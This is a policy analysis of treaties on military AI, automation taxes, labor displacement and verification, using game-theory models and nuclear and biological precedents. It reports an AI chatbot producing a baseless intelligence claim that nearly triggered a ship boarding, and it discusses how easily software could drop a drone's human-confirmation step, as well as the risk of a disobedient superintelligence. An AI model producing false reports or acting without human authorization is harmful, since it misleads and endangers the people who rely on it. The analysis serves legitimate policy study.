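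The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the evidence, since the investigators also blamed old images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the target databases still showed its old address. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the school strike in Minab, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

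Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes.

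If they are right, the school would still have been hit even if the United States had signed a treaty requiring a human to approve every strike. A better rule would specify what that person has to check. For example, it might require an officer to look at recent images of every fixed target, from a source other than the one that suggested the target. Any clear picture taken since 2018 should have raised doubts about the Minab site.

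Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added AI checks could well prevent another strike like the one in Minab, because software is good at detecting outdated images, such as a picture taken eight years earlier. They also make the human reviewers more dependent on AI.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

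A drone with a camera, a warhead and software that recognizes tanks might be programmed to fire only if the picture matches a tank and an operator has pressed "confirm". An engineer could remove the need for confirmation with a very small change to the code and send the new version to 10,000 drones overnight. An inspector who examined the drones before and after the update would see no physical difference.

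Nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show whether a weapon has a confirm button. Inspectors could read the software, but its owner could replace it after they left. The owner also has a good reason to keep the software secret, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognizes a tank can learn how to fool the drone.

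An agreement could avoid part of the problem by banning weapons that can attack on their own, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The September text comes close to this, although it describes autonomous weapons without banning them. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

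EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this wording may cover far more than governments intended. In a network, one sensor may find the target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and the closest weapon may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the text could make a sensor or a data system part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might contribute to an attack. Whether the definition covers a system such as Maven, which has no warhead, could therefore change from day to day.

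Negotiators therefore have to choose between restricting how weapons are used and restricting what they can do. A rule about use would allow ship-defense guns as long as a sailor approved each shot, but nobody could verify compliance. Compliance would be easier to verify if the rule covered capability, but such a rule would also ban guns that many navies already have and won't give up.

### Logs, exercises and hardware

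Records could show afterwards whether a person made the decision to attack. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armed forces keep a protected record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. Each force would deposit only a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters it. After a disputed strike, the state could open that one record to investigators and keep the rest secret.

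Such a log could also record how long the operator looked before pressing the button. If the typical time was two seconds, the state would struggle to claim that a human was in control. But a log can't show an attack that nobody logged, and a government that had broken the agreement might refuse to open its records, even if refusing made its rival suspicious. Logs would be most useful after an accident. Fujimoto and Benz worry that a state whose AI has fired by mistake may be unable to explain why, or to convince its rival that it won't happen again. A record that both sides could check would at least give their diplomats some evidence to discuss.

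States could also learn how automated an army is by observing its exercises. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules among European and North American states, a country that holds an exercise with at least 13,000 troops must invite foreign observers. Observers of a drone exercise could ask the host to jam the radio links. If the drones kept finding and hitting targets, they could clearly act alone, but turning back would be weaker evidence that they couldn't, since the host might have loaded different software for the visit. Observers could also see how many officers work on targets and whether they ever reject one. This is harder to fake, because an army that has dismissed its targeting staff can't train replacements in a week.

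Limits on hardware would be the easiest to check. States could agree on the number of long-range drones they own, how long each can stay in the air and how large a warhead it carries. These limits would reduce the damage drones could do if no person controlled them, but would not keep a person in control. Designers could also build human approval into the weapon, with a separate circuit that arms the warhead only after it receives a coded signal. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. On a cheap drone the owner could bypass the circuit, though changing 10,000 drones by hand takes longer than sending them new software and leaves traces. The circuit would also make the drone useless under jamming, when its owner most wants it to work.

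Fujimoto and Benz want to study limits on the compute that armed forces use for AI. They hypothesize that compute may predict danger better in military systems than in general ones. Such limits seem more promising for large planning systems than for weapons, since a model that recognizes tanks can run on one small chip. Even for planning systems, inspectors would have to stop armed forces from using civilian data centers.

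The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It still has no formal verification system, partly because so much of the research has peaceful uses and takes place in private laboratories. Military AI has the same problems, and software is easier to copy and hide than a laboratory. For now, a treaty could realistically provide for counting long-range drones and opening large exercises to observers. Countries would still mostly have to trust each other that officers really consider each target.

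## Agreements on labor, taxes and the pace of automation

Competition pushes companies to automate, as it does armies, though less strongly. A company that keeps its staff while competitors replace theirs with AI loses customers. A government can slow replacement at home with taxes or rules, but these raise its companies' costs above those of foreign competitors, and the work may move abroad.

### A tax that keeps a worker

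Suppose a clerk who processes insurance claims costs a company $60,000 a year, and an AI service would do the same work for $30,000. If the government puts a $35,000 tax on the service, the AI costs $65,000 and the company keeps the clerk. A competitor abroad pays no such tax and still gets the work done for $30,000.

The government can protect the company at home with a border charge of $35 on every claim that AI has processed abroad. It cannot impose that charge in a third country, where both companies may also be looking for customers.

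| Where the customer is | Cost per claim, domestic company with a clerk | Cost per claim, foreign company with AI |
|---|---|---|
| At home, no border charge | $60 | $30 |
| At home, with the border charge | $60 | $65 |
| In a third country | $60 | $30 |

Refunding the automation tax on exports, as governments normally do with value-added tax, would not help the company, because it employs a clerk and so has paid none of the tax. If the government refunded the tax on AI used for exports, companies would replace their export clerks with AI. To save the jobs, the government would have to subsidize exports by $30 a claim, or $30,000 a year for each clerk.

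A border charge on AI use is also hard to calculate. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon that producers emitted. Inspectors can estimate a steelworks' emissions from the fuel it burns. But a customs officer can't tell from a finished insurance claim whether a clerk or a model processed it, and a car contains the work of hundreds of suppliers, any of which may have used AI for design or accounting.

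A fixed tax would also become less effective over time, as a fixed compute cap does. If the price of the AI service fell to $10,000, the tax would have to exceed $50,000 to keep the clerk employed.

Still, states don't need an international agreement for a lot of work. Schools and hairdressers rarely compete with foreign ones, so a state could tax automation there by itself. For exported services, an agreement would have to include the main competing countries, but not every country.

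### Jobs lost to AI in another country

A country can also lose jobs to AI used elsewhere. If an American bank replaces its call center in Manila with AI, the bank keeps the savings and the Philippines loses the wages. A Philippine tax on AI would not stop this, because the bank would not have to pay it.

In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025 with about 1.9 million workers. That is roughly $21,000 per worker, so the $30,000 AI service in the example would be too expensive to replace the average Filipino worker, although it would replace the $60,000 clerk. An American tax on AI might move the clerk's job to Manila, and a border charge on AI would not prevent that.

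The evidence that AI is already destroying such jobs is mixed. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that call centers worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after never doing so in the previous 62 quarters on record. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. That doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, but a general slump is an unlikely explanation, because in middle-income countries call centers used to grow in step with other office work, and since ChatGPT appeared only the other office work has kept growing.

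Half of the workers who move on in those countries end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reach better-paid work such as technical support or software.

Yet the Philippine contact-center industry reported adding about 60,000 workers in 2025. Its association counts 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4 percent, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Both reports can be right, since the Philippines may be winning a larger share of a shrinking market. Punongbayan also points out that the industry might have hired more workers without AI. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes job growth slowing while revenue keeps rising.

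*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. The researchers who produced the estimate say that companies mostly never hired these workers, rather than dismissing them, and that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. Punongbayan cites two other American studies from 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment. Stanford researchers found that workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind their peers in other occupations, largely because of weaker hiring, but they call this an early indicator, not proof of cause.

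The clearest sign so far that AI is affecting jobs is that beginners have fewer openings, though the effects do not amount to mass unemployment. An agreement that only restricted layoffs would not address the shortage of openings.

### What states can do alone

States could use several instruments to slow replacement or share its gains. Each has a part that one government can manage by itself.

| Instrument | What a state can do alone | What needs an agreement |
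|---|---|---|
| Tax on automated labor | Tax AI used at home and end tax breaks for automation | Similar taxes in countries that compete for the same exports |
| Shared minimum rate | Collect the minimum on its own territory | Who may collect it when another state doesn't |
| Limit on the speed of replacement | Require notice or set a slower pace | A similar pace among competitors |
| Fund for displaced workers | Support its own workers | Payments from countries that gain to countries that lose |
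| Public ownership stakes | Buy shares on the market or take stakes in its own companies | A claim on companies based in other countries |

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a blueprint from April 2026, proposes measures that a state can take alone. As described in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026), every American would own part of a public fund that invests in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI. AI companies would help pay for the fund. Income support would expand automatically when job losses from AI passed a set level and shrink when the labor market recovered. The government would also sponsor trials of a 32-hour week at full pay.

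In its blueprint, OpenAI is more cautious about robot taxes than the headlines suggested. In the passage Fortune (2026) quotes, it recommends "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor", alongside higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. OpenAI's main worry is that the United States funds programs such as Social Security largely by taxing wages.

The United States could carry out much of this on its own because many of the leading AI companies are based there. The Philippines couldn't copy the plan, since it has no comparable companies to tax or take a stake in. The American fund also wouldn't owe anything to a dismissed worker in Manila.

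#### Taxes on automated labor

No tax office has a good unit for measuring automated labor. Spreadsheet software has replaced many bookkeepers, and nobody proposes to tax it. A tax on AI service spending would be easy to collect, but a company that ran a free model on its own computers would owe nothing.

Governments could start by ending the tax advantage that machines have over labor. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) estimates that the United States taxed labor at 25 to 34 percent and equipment and software at 5 to 10 percent. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment in 2017. Reducing such tax breaks also raises costs for exporters, but by far less than a $35,000 tax would.

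#### Limits on speed

A government could limit how quickly a company may reduce its staff. If 10 percent of a company's 1,000 clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, fewer than 480 remain after seven years, even though it has dismissed no one. A rule limiting the decline to 3 percent a year would leave about 810.

But a new company that never employed clerks would have nothing to reduce. It could do all its work with AI from the first day and take customers from the companies that obeyed the limit. The rule would therefore have to apply to a whole industry, perhaps through a limited number of permits to automate, and foreign competitors would have to be under a similar rule.

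#### Funds and ownership stakes

The European Union already has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, and since 2021 it has explicitly covered restructurings caused by automation. The fund pays mainly for retraining and help with job searches. A global fund would have to move money between countries with much weaker ties than EU members have.

The payouts need not be enormous. If 5 percent of the Philippines' contact-center workers lost their jobs in a year and each received $5,000, the fund would pay out $420 million. For comparison, Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global call-center operator, hopes to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The harder problem is proving that AI caused a particular job loss. A fund could avoid this problem by paying whenever employment in certain occupations fell sharply, for any reason, but it would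 then be more expensive.

A country can earn income from ownership stakes in AI companies without proving harm. A government with savings can buy shares in foreign AI companies today, as Norway's oil fund does. Poor countries have less to invest, so they would need an agreement that gave them shares or part of the returns. The countries where the companies are based would probably refuse to let foreign governments vote those shares, so the stakes would provide income but little influence over the companies.

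### The global minimum tax

The minimum tax on multinational companies is the best recent example of countries agreeing to limit tax competition. It sets a floor of 15 percent for companies with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* (September 2026). If such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes a top-up of roughly €10 million.

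The country where the company earned the profit can collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* calls this clever, because a low-tax country that refuses to collect the money probably leaves it to another country. Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects €5 billion from the 15 percent rate in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

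An automation tax could work the same way. The importing country would waive its $35 border charge if the exporter's own government had already collected $35, which would give that government a reason to collect the tax itself and keep the revenue. The European carbon charge has this feature. But the incentive would apply only to sales in countries that imposed the charge, and customs officers would still have to know how much AI was used to produce each import.

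More than 60 countries and territories have introduced the global minimum tax. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosted the negotiations, estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax receipts. The OECD had earlier forecast $155 billion to $192 billion. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) argues that the costs are strikingly large for such modest revenue.

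The global minimum tax doesn't seem to have reduced investment or employment in its first year, according to Andersen's *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026). That is encouraging for anyone who wants to tax AI profits. However, the underlying OECD paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, so it provides less evidence about much larger ones. Companies may also take longer than a year to move an investment.

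The United States then won an exemption. President Donald Trump withdrew American support in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to a compromise. For fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent no longer owe top-ups to their home country or to third countries, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). They still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned in its own territory. The official justification is that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Only the United States qualified when the deal was announced, according to the accounting network RSM. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) says that the members will review the arrangement in 2029.

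The United States, which had the most to lose from a shared rate, obtained an exception two years after the tax began. This is a bad sign for a tax on AI profits, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all American. But the agreement survived, and low-tax countries are still collecting the tax.

A minimum profit tax would also do little to slow automation. A company that saves $30,000 by replacing a clerk would pay $4,500 in tax at 15 percent and keep $25,500. The tax would go to the country where the company books its profit, which may not be the country where the clerk lived. Governments could still change where the tax goes. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that they asked the OECD in October 2026 to plan more work on taxing the digital economy. They are also negotiating a separate tax convention at the United Nations.

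### The International Labour Organization

The argument that one country's labor standards depend on another's is more than a century old. The constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, states that a nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. The ILO has 187 member states, and employers and unions vote in it alongside governments.

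The first convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO) limited the working day in industry to eight hours and the working week to 48. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did so too, and Britain never did. Countries that feared for their exports waited for each other, as they might with an automation tax. The ILO had more success with its 1999 convention against the worst forms of child labor, which every member had ratified by 2020. The number of children in child labor fell from 246 million in 2000 to 138 million in 2024. Rising incomes and better schools probably explain much of that fall, so the convention's contribution is unclear.

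Countries that ratify an ILO convention must report regularly on how they apply it. Independent lawyers read the reports, and each year a committee of governments, employers and unions questions some governments in public. Unions can also file complaints, which give the ILO information that a government would rather hide. But the ILO can't impose fines. Its strongest measure is to ask members to take action against a state. It first did this in 2000, over forced labor in Myanmar. Two years later Myanmar let an ILO officer into the country, and in 2007 it accepted a procedure for complaints about forced labor.

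The International Labour Organization's Convention 158, from 1982, comes close to addressing automation. It requires an employer who plans dismissals for technological reasons to inform and consult workers' representatives and to notify the authorities. Only about 35 countries have ratified it, and neither the United States nor China is among them. It slows dismissals but doesn't forbid them, and it doesn't apply when a company stops hiring.

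The ILO's work on AI has mostly been research. In 2025 it estimated that a quarter of workers worldwide were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 percent were in the most exposed group. A review it published in June 2026, cited by Punongbayan, found that large-scale displacement was still limited. According to Revelio Labs, an ILO working paper warns that the most exposed jobs in poorer countries are often the office jobs through which women and young people enter stable work.

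The ILO has also been preparing rules on platform work, such as food delivery through an app. In 2025 its members decided that these should include a binding convention. The drafts would regulate automated systems that assign work or suspend a worker's account, but they do not limit replacing workers with software, and no ILO convention seems to do so.

### The case against slowing automation

Many economists would rather let companies automate and then share the gains. In the example, the country spends $60,000 on work it could get for $30,000. If the company used the AI service and the government passed the whole $30,000 saving on to the clerk, the clerk would need to earn only $30,000 elsewhere to be as well off as before. Society would get both the processed claims and whatever the clerk produced in the new job. This argument depends on the clerk finding a new job, because a clerk who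 never worked again would have half the old income.

Economic models support small taxes on automation. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) puts the best tax on robots between 1 and 3.7 percent. That would add at most $1,110 to the price of a $30,000 service, which would not save the clerk's job. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles's *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) favors a tax only until today's workers in routine jobs retire, since younger people can still choose other occupations.

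Slowing AI could also hurt workers in poor countries. An article in Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early AI translation feature raised exports on eBay by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington suggests in the article that AI is now having a similar effect on labor by making it easier for people to sell their work across a language barrier. A worldwide limit on AI would hurt a Filipino worker who serves Japanese customers with the help of AI.

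These arguments are about income, but people can keep an income and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government which hands out the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over its citizens, while they lose their leverage over the government. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that the payments would last, because an economic and political elite that no longer needs workers has no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho thinks the elite might also undo reforms such as public education, and considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

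People who depend on the state for money can still have political power. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public payments, which politicians are afraid to cut. But these countries still need most younger citizens to work and pay taxes, and some to serve in the police. Nobody knows whether pensioners' votes would protect them as well in a country that needed hardly anyone to do these things.

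Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. The government would still be paying these workers, but teachers and nurses can strike, unlike people who only receive a payment. A strike would no longer put pressure on the government if it could replace the strikers with AI, so even this plan might eventually need a limit on how much work schools and hospitals delegate to AI.

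## Participation, cheating and inspection compared

A promise to keep human nurses in hospitals and a promise to keep AI training runs small both depend on whether other countries keep theirs. The two promises depend on different countries, and the damage from breaking them differs greatly.

| | Compute agreement | Integration agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The United States, China and the few places that make advanced chips | Likely enemies for armed forces, main competitors for exported services, nobody else for most domestic work |
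| What cheating pays | A slightly better model, or possibly lasting dominance | Lower wage bills, more customers or an edge in battle |
| How soon it shows | Probably soon at a very large site, perhaps never at a small one | Within months for mass dismissals, perhaps only in a war for drone software |
| Whether it can be undone | Owners can switch off chips, but copies of a model may survive | Governments can hire people again, but need years to train them |
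| What penalties exist | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions, sabotage or force | Tariffs, complaints and bad publicity |

A compute agreement needs to include every one of the few states capable of building the restricted system, because any one of them left outside could build what the others gave up. An integration agreement can be useful even if some states don't join, because most domestic work faces little foreign competition. For armed forces, geography matters most. Finland, for example, would want Russia to join but would care little whether Brazil did.

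The gains from cheating also differ. If the imaginary pension ministry secretly had 320 people rubber-stamp work meant for 4,000, it would save 3,680 salaries, or about $220 million a year at $60,000 each. That would help its budget but would not threaten a rival. An army that automates more than it admits might win a battle. A state that trained a model slightly above the compute cap would gain little, but one that obtained an obedient superintelligence might gain more than any state has ever gained by breaking a treaty.

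Detecting cheating helps most when the cheater can still undo it. Inspectors could close a secret data center without knowing whether they had found every copy of the model. The pension ministry could rehire, but if it trained 500 officials a year, it would need more than seven years to replace the 3,680 officials and would depend on the AI in the meantime. The country's citizens might also have lost some of the influence they would need to make the ministry rehire.

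The penalties for breaking a compute agreement are severe but hard to use, since states would be reluctant to bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons. Trade penalties are easier to use but slow. In 2004, the United States complained to the World Trade Organization about European subsidies for Airbus, but it didn't get permission to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year until 2019.

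Bad publicity can work faster. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls, and banks treat business with those countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimates that a listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. A list of states that had automated too fast would probably hurt them less, because banks avoid money launderers partly to protect themselves, while a government that has cut its wage bill may look like a better borrower.

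### How long cheating can stay hidden

The more cheating pays, the faster inspectors have to find it. A simple model from game theory shows how much faster.

Suppose two states decide every year whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points that year, which game theorists call the reward (R). If neither keeps it, each gets 2, the punishment (P). If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4, the temptation (T). Suppose cheating stays hidden for k years, after which the other state also abandons the agreement and both get 2 points a year forever. Each year counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

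An honest state's points then add up to R / (1 − δ). A cheater gets T for k years and P from then on, for a total of

(T × (1 − δ^k) + P × δ^k) / (1 − δ)

Honesty pays at least as well when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the right side is 1/2. If δ is 0.9, inspectors have a little over 6.5 years to discover the cheating. An honest state gets 30 points in total, compared with 28.2 for a cheater discovered after five years and 31.4 for one discovered after eight.

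If cheating yields 10 points instead of 4, the right side rises to 7/8, and inspectors have only about 1.3 years. They also have less time if governments care less about the future, for example because they expect to lose the next election or think the agreement will soon collapse anyway.

| Points a year for cheating alone | Time to discovery if δ = 0.9 | Time to discovery if δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
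| 4 | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 3.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 1.3 years | 4.5 months |

In practice, inspectors have a certain chance of finding a violation each year. If that chance is q, and the agreement again collapses after discovery, honesty pays when

q ≥ (1 − δ) × (T − R) / (δ × (R − P))

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, an 11 percent chance of detection each year is enough to deter cheating if cheating yields 4 points. If it yields 10, the chance has to be 78 percent.

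The points are invented, but the difference between 11 and 78 percent illustrates how poor inspection can protect a promise that nobody gains much by breaking. Journalists, unions and disgruntled staff may well have an 11 percent chance each year of revealing that a ministry's reviewers no longer review anything. But nobody currently has a 78 percent chance of finding a hidden site with 1,000 chips. In 23 days, such a site could pass the threshold for the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

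### Where the model fails

If a government were certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own people, it would expect cheating to leave it worse off than restraint. T would then be smaller than R, and the condition would hold however long the cheating stayed hidden. If two governments both believed this, and each knew that the other did, they would need inspectors mainly to watch their own companies.

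Few governments are likely to be that certain. Suppose that a future of joint restraint is worth 30 points, as before, that an obedient superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it, and that a disobedient one leaves that state with nothing. Cheating then has the higher expected value if the chance of disaster is below 70 percent. At a 10 percent chance, which many AI researchers would accept as reasonable, cheating is worth 90 points. If an obedient superintelligence is worth only 40 points, any risk above 25 percent is enough to deter cheating. A cautious leader might refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction whatever the possible gain, but a treaty can't depend on every leader being cautious.

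The model fails more seriously if the cheater wins outright. It assumes that the other state can respond after k years, but nobody can punish a state whose superintelligence has made it unbeatable. That state's high payoff would continue forever, so no amount of concern for the future would make honesty the better choice. The outcome then depends on whether the other members can stop the project in time. If a secret project needs 18 months, and the other members need four months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have 14 months to find it.

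Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on this kind of prevention. It argues that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, with or without a treaty, and that expecting sabotage will deter states from trying. But a state can only sabotage a project it knows about, and it may start a war if it misjudges a rival's project.

An integration agreement rarely has such a finishing line, so discovering a violation late is still useful. Its weakness is that the people who sign it may not want it to succeed. Citizens would lose influence if every state automated its offices and police, but a ruler might like an administration that never refuses an order. If that ruler values joint restraint at 3 points and automation everywhere at 3.5, the ruler gains when the agreement collapses, and inspection cannot remove that incentive.

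### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear inspectors already work to deadlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. The deadline is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

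The agency can try to meet these deadlines because nuclear material can be counted. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrived and minus what left, should equal the stock at the end. Counting is still difficult at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the possible error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

Counting also can't reveal what a state never declared. In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors see its declared material while its scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex. Inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They did much better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But the available penalties were too weak or too risky to use, and North Korea left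 the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

South Africa shows that a state can give up nuclear weapons and prove it. It dismantled its six weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later opened its production records, which inspectors compared with the remaining uranium. A state that had trained a forbidden model could not give similar proof that it had deleted the model, because deletion leaves no material to measure.

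Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. Inspections helped keep the number down, as did American alliances and the high cost of a bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it, and was already expanding a secret weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a violation, the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the plant. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

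The program therefore stayed largely hidden for 14 years after the treaty took effect. In the model, with δ at 0.9, detection after such a long delay deters a state only if cheating alone yields less than 3.3 points, barely more than the 3 for honesty. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections in both countries might have corrected that belief.

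Inspectors can count chips as they count plutonium, but software that lets a drone fire by itself is hard to detect, as biological weapons are. The use of AI in civil administration is easier to monitor than either chips or drone software. If a ministry dismisses 3,680 people, each of them is a potential witness, and anyone whose pension claim it rejects may go to court.

### Whether uses are easier to govern than capability

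In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Amir (2026) argues that governments can no longer stop AI's advance and should limit its most dangerous uses instead. A pause requires each state to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same. The ingredients of AI are also harder to inspect than a centrifuge because they are spread across the world economy. As evidence, Amir cites the Chinese company SMIC, which was producing advanced 7-nanometer chips for Huawei within a year of the American controls meant to prevent it.

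Amir would start with two restraints. A person would have to authorize any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide, and rival powers would set up crisis lines for false alarms and similar emergencies. Amir calls these restraints self-enforcing because a state benefits from each of them whatever its rivals do. For example, an army whose own systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first. In the model, this means T is smaller than R.

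This is convincing for crisis lines and probably for nuclear launches. It is much less convincing for battlefields like Ukraine's, where, as Amir notes, AI changed the fighting faster than states could respond by treaty. Amir's two restraints also do not limit automation in ministries or labor markets, where it can strongly benefit a ruler or an exporter.

Governments may also disagree about which restraints serve their own interests. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. His decision needed no outside enforcement. The Soviet government later signed a treaty banning the weapons but built more, evidently because it judged their usefulness differently.

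Amir's evidence against limits on capability also has a gap. Export controls target a country that does everything it can to get around them, whereas a country that joined an agreement would have consented to inspections. The SMIC example is therefore a better argument against denying chips to non-members, a measure that the draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on, than against counting chips in member states.

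Verifying either kind of agreement is close to impossible today if a government is determined to cheat. This is a valid objection to promises that a state could gain enormously by breaking. But many smaller promises don't need proof of compliance, because a state would gain little by breaking them.

Smaller promises may also change states' behavior less. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. A ban on letting software launch nuclear missiles would probably hold for that reason. It would still be worth having, because a future government would have to explain itself before abandoning the ban.

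### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The two countries agreed in May 2026 to hold talks again and set up a regular dialogue that September.

A near miss at sea may have contributed to an American proposal that the US and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later,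 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the Americans proposed the warning system. The commentary infers from the dates that the two events are connected, but neither government has confirmed this.

After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" and the American one "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, so the announcement doesn't mean the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the strict sense.

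The channel could help with an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either country does. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that it has no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. She therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, and compares it to the voluntary steps that helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid misunderstandings.

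The rules of the U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents are unclear. According to 虎嗅网, the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and China didn't want the United States to decide this alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

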